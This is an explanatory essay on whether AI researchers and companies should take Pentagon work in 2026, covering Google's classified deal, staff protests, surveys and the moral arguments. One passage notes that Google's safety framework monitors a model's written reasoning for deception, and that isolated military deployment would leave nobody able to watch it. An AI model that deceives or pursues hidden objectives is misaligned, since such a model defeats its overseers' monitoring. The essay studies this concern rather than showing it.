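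The suspicion did not stop Google from winning its classified agreement in late April, but it may have weakened Google's position in the negotiations. That would help explain why Google accepted looser limits than OpenAI did. This is conjecture, and Google may instead have cared less about the limits or wanted something else more.

There is stronger evidence for the effect on researchers' freedom to speak. The former official said that the Pentagon's decision makers took the brief as a sign of how Google might behave. Managers who want military contracts therefore have a commercial reason to discourage researchers from publicly criticising military AI, even in a personal capacity.

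### Google leaves a drone contest

Google turned down one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Software would convert a spoken command such as "left" into digital instructions. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and work covering "launch to termination".

Google's proposal was among the successful entries, but the company withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that it did so after an ethics review, according to internal records. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing". In the full article, republished by the drone news site UAS Vision, a spokesperson said that Google wanted to concentrate on projects where its models are most effective, but did not address questions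 about the ethics review. Both reasons could be true, and Google gave up little money by leaving. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so not all the pressure from staff was against military work.

Eleven weeks later, Google had agreed to supply its models for any lawful government purpose. Turner's explanation is that ethics reviewers can stop a project when they know what it is for. Under an any-lawful-use contract, the Pentagon need not tell Google about each use, so the reviewers have nothing specific to reject. Google's spokesperson also said that giving the Pentagon access to existing models does not amount to developing custom ones for it.

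Anthropic submitted a proposal to the same contest during its dispute with the Pentagon over use limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company judged that the work would not breach its ban on fully autonomous weapons and would help develop and test the technology. The organisers chose OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, but not Anthropic.

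A developer's published policy is a poor guide to which military research it will do. Anthropic, which has a firm limit on autonomous weapons, tried to join the contest for research on autonomous swarms, while the company that had dropped its weapons ban withdrew. Anthropic missed this chance to test its methods because the organisers turned it down, not because it abstained.

### What researchers told two surveys

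Two surveys from just after Google's exit from Maven asked AI specialists about military work. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed people in industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its title combines one respondent's reason to work for the Pentagon with another's reason not to. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences.

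| | Aiken and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 160 AI professionals in US industry | 524 machine-learning researchers |
| Dates | March to May 2020 | September and October 2019 |
| Response rate | 4% | 17% |
| Question | How do you feel about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project? | Do you support or oppose other researchers working on a given military use? |
| Main result | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative | 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 6% strongly opposed work on logistics |

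Aiken and colleagues asked about Pentagon projects in general, while Zhang and colleagues named particular uses, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. Someone could be willing to plan the army's fuel deliveries but strongly oppose a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Aiken and colleagues tested this in an experiment that varied whether a hypothetical project would serve the Pentagon's back offices, humanitarian relief or the battlefield. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian relief than on either of the other two. Their reluctance to do back-office work suggests that avoiding harm was not their only concern. The most compelling reasons they gave for taking part were interesting research and the chance to do good. Discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology was among the most common reasons to refuse.

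About 40 per cent said that stronger commitments to safety and privacy would make them more willing to take part. Limits on how the Pentagon can use researchers' work may therefore also help it recruit them. Respondents also viewed basic research more favourably than applied research, though only 42 people answered that question.

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Some 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. In the same survey, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 58 per cent strongly opposed work on such weapons. If both percentages hold for the whole group, at least 26 per cent held both views. An employer that took on such work would therefore risk upsetting some of those who wanted safety to have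 a higher priority, though many of them may not have worked on safety themselves.

Neither sample supports precise conclusions. Aiken and colleagues found their subjects through LinkedIn, emailed about 4,000 of them and heard from one in 25. Even if those who replied were typical, chance could move the 38 per cent figure by about eight points either way. An invitation that did not mention defence drew no more replies, which is some evidence that the topic did not put people off. People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more favourable to them, but they may have chosen that work because they already approved of it.

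Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at competitive conferences, and many of the engineers who build military systems never publish there. Saying one would resign is also much easier than resigning. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the use of large language models in military operations, any of which could have changed opinion in either direction.

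### What staff did in 2026

Researchers at Google began to organise in February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands. About 250 of them signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the same limits. In March, Dean signed the AI company employees' court brief supporting Anthropic. By Turner's count, 18 of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind.

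In late April 2026, nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The total later reached about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. About 4,000 had signed the protest against Maven, but the totals are not directly comparable because the 2026 letter demanded more. It opposed all classified work, including uses that many critics of autonomous weapons would accept. Turner signed it but thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

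Google did not give way, telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A spokesperson said the company still believed that, without appropriate human oversight, nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that staff had less power than in 2018. Layoffs had made jobs less secure, and managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find allies. The anonymous researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google never clearly told them.

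OpenAI's managers conceded more. After its February agreement, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company renegotiated its surveillance terms. Staff and customers applied pressure at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. But Google faced no comparable public reaction, which suggests customers made a difference.

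A few individuals may have had more leverage than a thousand signatories. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in the researcher Noam Shazeer and part of his team. That is more than ten times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract. If a handful of such people had credibly threatened to leave, Google would have had a financial reason to listen. Turner based his campaign on this idea.

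### Turner's account

Turner gives one participant's account, at length in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and more briefly in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He withholds most of what people told him privately and warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of those conversations.

By Turner's account, he first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. When the Pentagon began to press AI companies for unrestricted use, he turned to the classified agreement. He reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred engineers but would struggle to replace Dean, who co-led work on its Gemini models and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised the February petition to show Dean that he had support, and recruited Dean and seven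 other DeepMind signatories for the legal brief.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of any lawful use. It contained two main limits:

- Google's AI would not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack. A neutral auditor would check compliance.
- The AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

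The first limit allowed defences against incoming missiles, and the proposal also allowed logistics, research and targeted intelligence work. A board of seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule the board, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would disclose it. The proposal was applied ethics research, an attempt to turn broad principles into verifiable terms. Turner says that specialists in military and surveillance law praised it.

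On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean lead the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Google signed before the end of April. Turner learned of the signing late one night from a group chat and left the company on 9 June.

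Turner thinks a threat by Dean to resign would have won at least some binding limits, so he infers that Dean never made one. But the Pentagon's policy since January had been to demand that every supplier allow any lawful use, so Dean could have threatened to resign and still won no limits. Turner replies more generally that Google could have walked away if the Pentagon refused to accept limits. He also believes the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant, which fits the report in The New York Times, but there is no evidence that the brief improved the terms.

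Hassabis, one of Google's leaders, defended the policy in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He also maintained that Google's principles had not changed, because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner correctly points out that the 2018 principles also ruled out weapons altogether, though this does not settle whether Google should have kept the ban.

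### Who left, and what it did to research

Three people are known to have left Google over its military work in 2026. Turner was the first. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, announced his resignation in June and said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Months earlier, she had used sick leave and holiday to stop work temporarily the day after the Pentagon agreement became known.

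Only one of the three people known to have resigned worked on alignment, so these resignations are weak evidence that Google's safety research lost many people, though others may have left quietly. Biddle contrasts Liguori with a wave of researchers who resigned because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Anyone counting departures from safety teams would have to separate those two motives, although some people probably have both. Liguori also objected to the race to deploy AI agents.

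Other prominent departures are easy to misread as protests.

| Person | Position | What is known about the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist | Left in August 2026 to start a company |
| John Jumper | DeepMind scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold | Moved to Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | Leading Gemini researcher | Moved to OpenAI, which also has a Pentagon agreement |
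| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | Resigned with a letter warning of a world "in peril" |

According to *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026), Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments. Google described the parting as friendly and said it would invest in the company. A comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, evidently by Turner, praised Dean for honouring his pledge but left open whether the Pentagon agreement influenced his decision to leave.

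Jumper and two other AlphaFold scientists moved from Google, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to Anthropic, which had refused them. They may have preferred Anthropic's position on military use, but Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) mentions their exits alongside staff complaints that power was shifting from London to California, a shift that Google disputes. They were also best known for predicting the shapes of proteins, so their moves are weak evidence of where safety researchers go. Sharma's resignation is another reason for caution, because he led a safety team at Anthropic and left in the same year that it refused the Pentagon's terms. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, credits him with work on defences against bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases.

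The claim that firm limits attract safety researchers therefore remains unproven. Turner, whose motive is clearest, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, contacted no competing laboratory and now works on alignment independently. He kept his freedom to criticise Google, which he has used, but gave up access to its unreleased models and computing power. It is too early to tell whether his research will suffer from this or whether he will choose more useful questions outside the company.

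It is also unclear whether safety researchers who stayed at Google gained or lost influence. The drone decision indicates that in February ethics reviewers could still stop a project. The April agreement suggests that they had little say over its terms, or that managers overruled them. Hassabis handed over the day-to-day running of DeepMind in August, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), though he said he wanted more time to influence how AI develops. Dean has also left, so staff who oppose autonomous weapons have lost a senior manager who had publicly supported Anthropic.

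The contracts may affect safety researchers' influence more than resignations do. Unlike OpenAI, Google is not known to have secured its safety researchers a role in classified use, and the anonymous researcher said staff worried about uses they could not see or verify. Turner gives a technical reason for the same concern. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but he guesses that the military will run Gemini on isolated computers that send nothing back to the company. Google's safety researchers could not then do the monitoring, and the Pentagon would have to train its own people. If he is right, safety researchers who stay at Google will have no direct way to learn how Gemini behaves in classified use.

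## Does staying out or taking part do more for safety and ethics?

A safety researcher who dislikes an employer's military contracts can stay and try to make the systems safer, or leave and expect somebody else to take the job. A company deciding whether to sign such a contract faces much the same choice. Philosophers debated this choice decades before AI companies existed, using the standard example of a chemist called George.

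### George's job offer

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a young chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. His wife has to work, which strains the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

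Utilitarians judge an act by the good and harm it does to everyone it affects. They would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams complained that they would find this answer obvious. Their method leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. Williams connected this idea with integrity, which involves living by your deepest commitments. George no longer has a commitment if he has to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference to weigh against everybody else's.

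Williams thought that a person's commitments can be outweighed. In his other case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners from execution by shooting one of them himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right to say Jim should shoot, but he objected to treating the choice as easy. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, gives a common complaint that Williams offers George little help beyond telling him to consult his commitments, and that a utilitarian will ask whether those commitments are worth having.

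George would do good by being a less eager weapons chemist than his rival, whereas an AI safety researcher would do good by being better at the job, for example by finding faults that a replacement would miss. The researcher doesn't need to deceive the employer, but the work may give the military a more effective weapon.

Williams also thought that George's choice would set no precedent because it was not public enough. But a leading AI company's choice, such as Anthropic's refusal, is public enough to influence others.

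### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument as a general excuse. He believed that consequences decide whether an act is right, so he could not simply dismiss the argument.

Glover began with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when a harm builds up gradually, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. By this reasoning, an engineer who writes a small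 part of a targeting system cannot excuse the work by saying that the part is small.

The excuse about replacement is harder to answer. If a weapon will arrive on the same day whoever takes the job, there is no extra harm to share out. Glover replied that people who use this excuse usually forget the side effects of their choice:

- Someone who refuses can look for more useful research. The rival for the job is probably not choosing work by its usefulness.
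- Colleagues who respect a scientist may think better of weapons research once that scientist joins it. A refusal on principle slightly improves the moral climate.
- Someone who refuses can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.
- Someone who takes the job and deliberately works slowly has to keep lying, and the habit may spread to the rest of that person's life.

Glover thought people often underestimated what he called spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next person's. A small party that wins a few more votes looks more worth voting for, so it wins still more. Both refusals and acceptances of military work could spread this way. In 2026 Google could argue that its rivals had already agreed to similar terms. Glover admitted that people often cannot tell when a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

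Sometimes the side effects are too small to matter. Glover said we should accept the excuse from a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, who sounds much like George. He rejected a rule he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who lived by this rule but thought it could lead them to put their own purity above other people's lives. He would have said this of Jim if Jim had refused to shoot because an article by Williams had taught him to protect his integrity.

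Williams and Glover would often give a researcher the same advice for different reasons. They would disagree about a researcher whose refusal nobody would notice and whose replacement would be worse. Williams would still count the researcher's own part in the harm as a reason to refuse.

### The case for taking part

Schmitt's question about who is left in the room assumes that those people can change what happens. In the column for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Schmitt argues that defence organisations will feel far less pressure to change if no critical scholars deal with them. Staying away is easier because it spares researchers the judgment of their peers.

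Perhaps the most compelling example for Schmitt concerns hypersonic missiles. In the same issue, C. L. Tracy argued that engineers have a duty to tell policymakers accurately what a weapon can do, since they can otherwise make hype look credible. Critics inside defence therefore have a specific job that requires technical knowledge. Parnas did something similar with missile defence software.

But a researcher can be present and have no influence. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of AI researchers say established colleagues warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person" in their fields. They came to wonder whether critical work could change what a field studies, or whether others would accept it only when it supported existing plans. They were describing academic research, but Turner reached a similar view at Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* concludes that powerful people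 there had failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Schmitt's argument is strongest where the critic has some power, such as the right to see or publish test results.

CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published within weeks of Google's decision to leave Maven, said that such withdrawals created "a great moral hazard". Economists use "moral hazard" to describe people taking more risk because others will bear the consequences. The phrase fits if researchers who withdraw keep a clear conscience while soldiers and civilians live with worse systems. The commentary held that armed forces would adopt AI as inevitably as they had adopted electricity, and that they would need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits.

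Even if a military is certain to adopt a technology, it may not adopt every use of it. Industrial chemistry spread worldwide, but almost all states have since agreed to ban chemical weapons. The commentary's title calls for help with only some military work, so a researcher could agree with it and still refuse to build an autonomous weapon.

*AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article in The Conversation, responded to the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. It argued that researchers who engaged with such weapons could make them behave more ethically and could also learn about moral cognition, or how people and machines make moral judgments. Arkin's ethical governor was an attempt to make armed robots behave more ethically, but it could not help anyone decide whether to build one.

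Defenders of AICRAFT, DARPA's small programme for alignment researchers, argued that the Pentagon would build AI systems even if every alignment researcher refused its money, but with fewer and worse safeguards. Researchers who refused the money to avoid complicity would therefore, they said, bring about the outcome they feared. They added that the military has both the money and the motive to solve alignment, since it cannot deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives.

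Their first point is a good one when the work needs direct help from scarce specialists. It is weaker for published research, because the Pentagon can read and use papers by a researcher who refuses its money. They also overstate the Pentagon's motive, since it has put speed ahead of alignment and may well deploy systems that an alignment researcher would hold back.

A conscientious person can also do less harm in a harmful job than whoever would otherwise hold it. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) uses this point to defend people who take well-paid jobs in controversial industries, including arms, and give much of the money away. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews.

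MacAskill accepted for the sake of argument that Williams was right about George, whose deepest commitments the job would violate. But he thought many people either have no such commitment or hold one mistakenly, because they have not seen that the job could serve their deeper aims. He also granted that colleagues might corrupt an idealist, and suggested that idealists announce their intentions publicly so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Schindler's example is of limited help to AI researchers because he knew whom he was saving, whereas a researcher on a classified project may never learn whether a safeguard saved anyone.

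### The case for staying out

One objection to military work, which does not depend on its results, is that someone who helps make a weapon shares responsibility for what it does, even if another person would have made it anyway. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) apply a broader version of this idea to AI researchers. They use Michael Rothberg's concept of an "implicated subject", a person who contributes to an unjust system or benefits from it without controlling it or directly causing the harm.

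Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia write that the US Department of Defense has funded AI research heavily since the 1960s, and that large technology companies, which also work with armed forces, now produce about a quarter of the papers at AI conferences. They say researchers gain grants, high salaries and status from this arrangement. They want researchers to recognise their position and use it, for example by refusing military money, forming coalitions and supporting protests. They do not want to blame researchers.

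The concept covers almost everyone in the field, so it is little help in judging a particular contract. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), many AI weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge. People who refuse every military grant may still have contributed to a weapon, and they can't tell from the concept whether testing that weapon's safeguards would make their position better or worse. The plant biologist Arthur Galston, whose early research contributed to the defoliants that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, thought that a scientist worried about a discovery had to stay involved with it to the end.

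Basic research is a harder case. Defenders of AICRAFT pointed out that it funds only basic research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia reply that this category gives scientists a "moral shelter". They rely on Widder and colleagues' study of Pentagon calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. Some calls set criteria such as building long-term relationships between university researchers and the department, or training students for the defence workforce.

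This is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants from basic research, but it does not make the research less useful to others. A published method for detecting deception in a model would help hospitals as much as armies. Training students for defence work could also give the Pentagon the testers it lacks. People who want the Pentagon to test its systems better would see that as a benefit, but people who want it to have fewer systems might not.

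Glover's point about colleagues, that their taking part makes the work more respectable, applies strongly to famous laboratories. A critic of AICRAFT compared it to an oil company recruiting people at an environmental conference to work on greener drilling. The company could use their help, but the critic doubted that the conference was meant for that. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly complain that AI companies apply the language of safety to systems that do not merit it. An ordinary researcher, however, has little prestige to lend, and one who publishes a system's faults may damage its reputation more than an outside critic could.

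**Easier deployment.** The same critic feared that aligning AI for a military would let that military build more dangerous systems. Better safety can lead to more use. If a repair halves a weapon's failure rate and commanders then use it three times as often, the expected number of failures rises by half. But withholding the repair protects people only if commanders then keep the weapon out of service. A Pentagon that accepts imperfect alignment might use the unrepaired weapon as often as it would the repaired one.

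A military contract can make researchers less independent by giving them a reason to keep quiet. The pressure grows with the share of their income at stake, so a professor with one small defence grant can leave military work more easily than a company built around military sales. But researchers also get some independence from knowledge, which Parnas gained through years of military work.

**International cooperation.** If a safety laboratory works for the Pentagon, researchers in a rival country may suspect that its proposals are meant to give the United States an advantage. Either government may also classify results that both countries need. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an encouraging example for people who leave military work. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he left the Manhattan Project, which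 built the first atomic bombs, after deciding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He had worked on the atomic bomb himself, and other participants kept advising their governments about weapons, so military work did not prevent scientists on opposing sides from cooperating. One AI company's abstention would also do little to reassure a foreign government that could see the company's competitors supplying the same military.

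### An invented example

Much of the disagreement about consequences is over how likely another developer is to replace one that abstains, and how much worse the replacement would be. The following example uses invented risks and probabilities to show how these two factors interact.

A company is deciding whether to supply a military with an AI planning system. If it does, there is a 6 per cent chance of a serious accident (r<sub>in</sub>). If a less careful company supplies the system instead, the chance is 9 per cent (r<sub>out</sub>). If nobody supplies one, the military keeps its older methods, which carry a 2 per cent chance of a comparable accident (r<sub>0</sub>). The chance that another company steps in after a refusal is p. Taking part lowers the risk only if:

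r<sub>in</sub> < p × r<sub>out</sub> + (1 − p) × r<sub>0</sub>

If p is 0.9, refusing leaves a risk of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 per cent, so taking part would be safer. If p is 0.5, refusing leaves a risk of 5.5 per cent, so staying out would be safer. The two choices carry equal risk when p is about 0.57.

The result depends heavily on the company's estimate of its own safety. If its own risk is really 8 per cent, taking part would lower the risk only if p were above about 0.86. If it is no safer than its replacement, taking part cannot lower the risk, whatever the value of p. Every company has a commercial reason to believe that it is more careful than the others, and if they all believe this, they may all take part because they think it lowers the risk.

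In practice, p is probably high for most companies. Bowne notes that many technology giants competed for Pentagon contracts after Google withdrew. Anthropic may have been harder to replace, because the Pentagon had difficulty removing Claude.

An individual specialist can be harder to replace than a company. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains why the careers charity came to give less weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. An employer may fail to fill a skilled post at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. The charity also apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which it had used as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Even if a replacement would have caused half the harm, the person who takes the job is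 still responsible for the other half, which can be serious.

### When several firms refuse together

A single company can do little to change p, but several companies acting together can. Suppose each remaining rival independently has a chance q of accepting the contract. With N rivals, the chance that at least one accepts is p = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies in its May agreements on classified networks. If one of them refuses, seven are left. The table keeps the invented risks and sets q at 30 per cent.

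| Rivals left | Chance that one accepts | Risk after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 92% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 66% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 51% | 5.6% |

If taking part carries a 6 per cent risk, refusing would be safer only if at least six of the eight companies refused. Even then, refusing could backfire if the two remaining companies were the least careful. If those two had a risk of 12 per cent instead of 9, the overall risk would be 7.1 per cent, and it would have been safer for the most careful of the six to sign.

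A q of 30 per cent is also generous, since all eight companies reached agreements in May. If each of the last two rivals had a 90 per cent chance of accepting, at least one almost certainly would. Joint refusal then works only if it includes nearly every capable supplier or makes the others less willing to accept, as in one of Glover's spirals. There may be fewer than eight capable suppliers, because some of these companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing. But in the United States, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can raise antitrust problems, which makes open coordination risky.

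Bostrom and colleagues used the same formula for a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Several people want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether a project is harmful. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group. When each of four people has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgments before acting alone.

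"The Unilateralist's Curse" argues that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, a harmful project is more likely to go ahead, because only one of them has to misjudge it. The paper does not discuss military contracts, but its reasoning applies to them. A supplier that alone considers an autonomous weapon safe enough should treat its rivals' doubts as evidence against its own judgment. One person can also wrongly block a project that everyone else thinks is good, so a sole supplier should be just as cautious about refusing. However, the paper assumes that everyone shares the same unselfish aim. Companies competing for the same customer do not, so their agreement that a contract is safe is weaker evidence.

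Refusing military work is riskier for some researchers than for others. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that a tenured professor can influence funding decisions, while an early-career researcher has less freedom, and that an international student may run extra risks by protesting. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that universities require a formal review before anyone accepts a military grant, partners with a defence company or releases sensitive work, and that they protect the careers of people who refuse. Such rules would make it easier for individuals to refuse, but if only one university adopted them, it might still lose its grants to another.

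### What the calculation leaves out

The example includes only accidents. A planning system might also help a country defend itself or spare civilians, and those benefits should be weighed against the accidents. The example also leaves out time. If a replacement needs two years to catch up, refusing keeps the risk lower for those two years, during which researchers can improve their methods or governments can write rules.

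It also leaves out what the replacement would have done instead and how one decision affects later ones. A researcher who takes a military safety post may free the next-best candidate to do safety work at a hospital or a civilian laboratory, as 80,000 Hours' reasoning implies. A company that signs a contract may make its competitors more willing to sign, which raises p for the next one.

Even a calculation that included all this would not answer Williams, because it would treat a death caused by a researcher's work as equal to one caused by a replacement's work, and George's objection was that they are not equal to him. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Most moral theories that do not rest entirely on consequences agree.

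The largest gap is that nobody has published measured values of r<sub>in</sub>, r<sub>out</sub> or r<sub>0</sub> for a military AI system. Bowne found little research beyond anecdotal case studies even on the simpler question of how far ethical concerns influence AI companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

### Use limits, defensive work and outside study

Some developers and researchers seek a middle ground between refusing all military work and accepting any lawful use. A developer that sets use limits stays involved but tries to lower r<sub>in</sub> by forbidding the most dangerous uses. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute objected that companies could not ensure that a military would use their help as they intended. Anthropic's limits had this weakness, which OpenAI hopes to avoid by running its own filters.

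Limits on use also require a customer willing to accept them, as Anthropic found. They are therefore most useful when the developer can check that the customer is following them and when rival suppliers insist on the same limits.

Other people accept only defensive work. Schmitt notes that researchers commonly refuse to work on weapons systems. In AI, this limit would allow work such as repairing vulnerable software or treating wounded soldiers. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that many researchers would find such work acceptable.

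The line between defence and attack is not always clear. A program that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. A reliable missile shield might make its owner more willing to strike first, which was one of the worries about SDI. An individual can usually still apply the rule by choosing projects. This is harder for a company that sells a general-purpose model, because the same model can schedule ambulances and rank targets. The company would need to limit how customers use the model for the rule to be effective.

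A third position is to study military AI without taking military money, though Schmitt expects direct contact with defence agencies to give scholars more influence. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works at CNAS, told Knight (2018) that AI researchers who want change need to do more than opt out. He wanted them to explain their concerns and AI's limits to policymakers and military professionals, which they can do without a defence contract.

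The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has warned defence planners that automating weapons and command systems could cause unintended escalation. It also set out questions to help them build AI they can control.

Researchers like these can criticise a weapon's purpose without risking a defence grant, and they can test public models in simulated military settings. But they seldom see the model, the prompts or the accident reports from a real deployment. Security clearances, which CNAS's *Off Target* proposes for outside experts, would let some of them see this evidence. They would then have to accept limits on what they could publish, and would lose some of the independence they had as outsiders.
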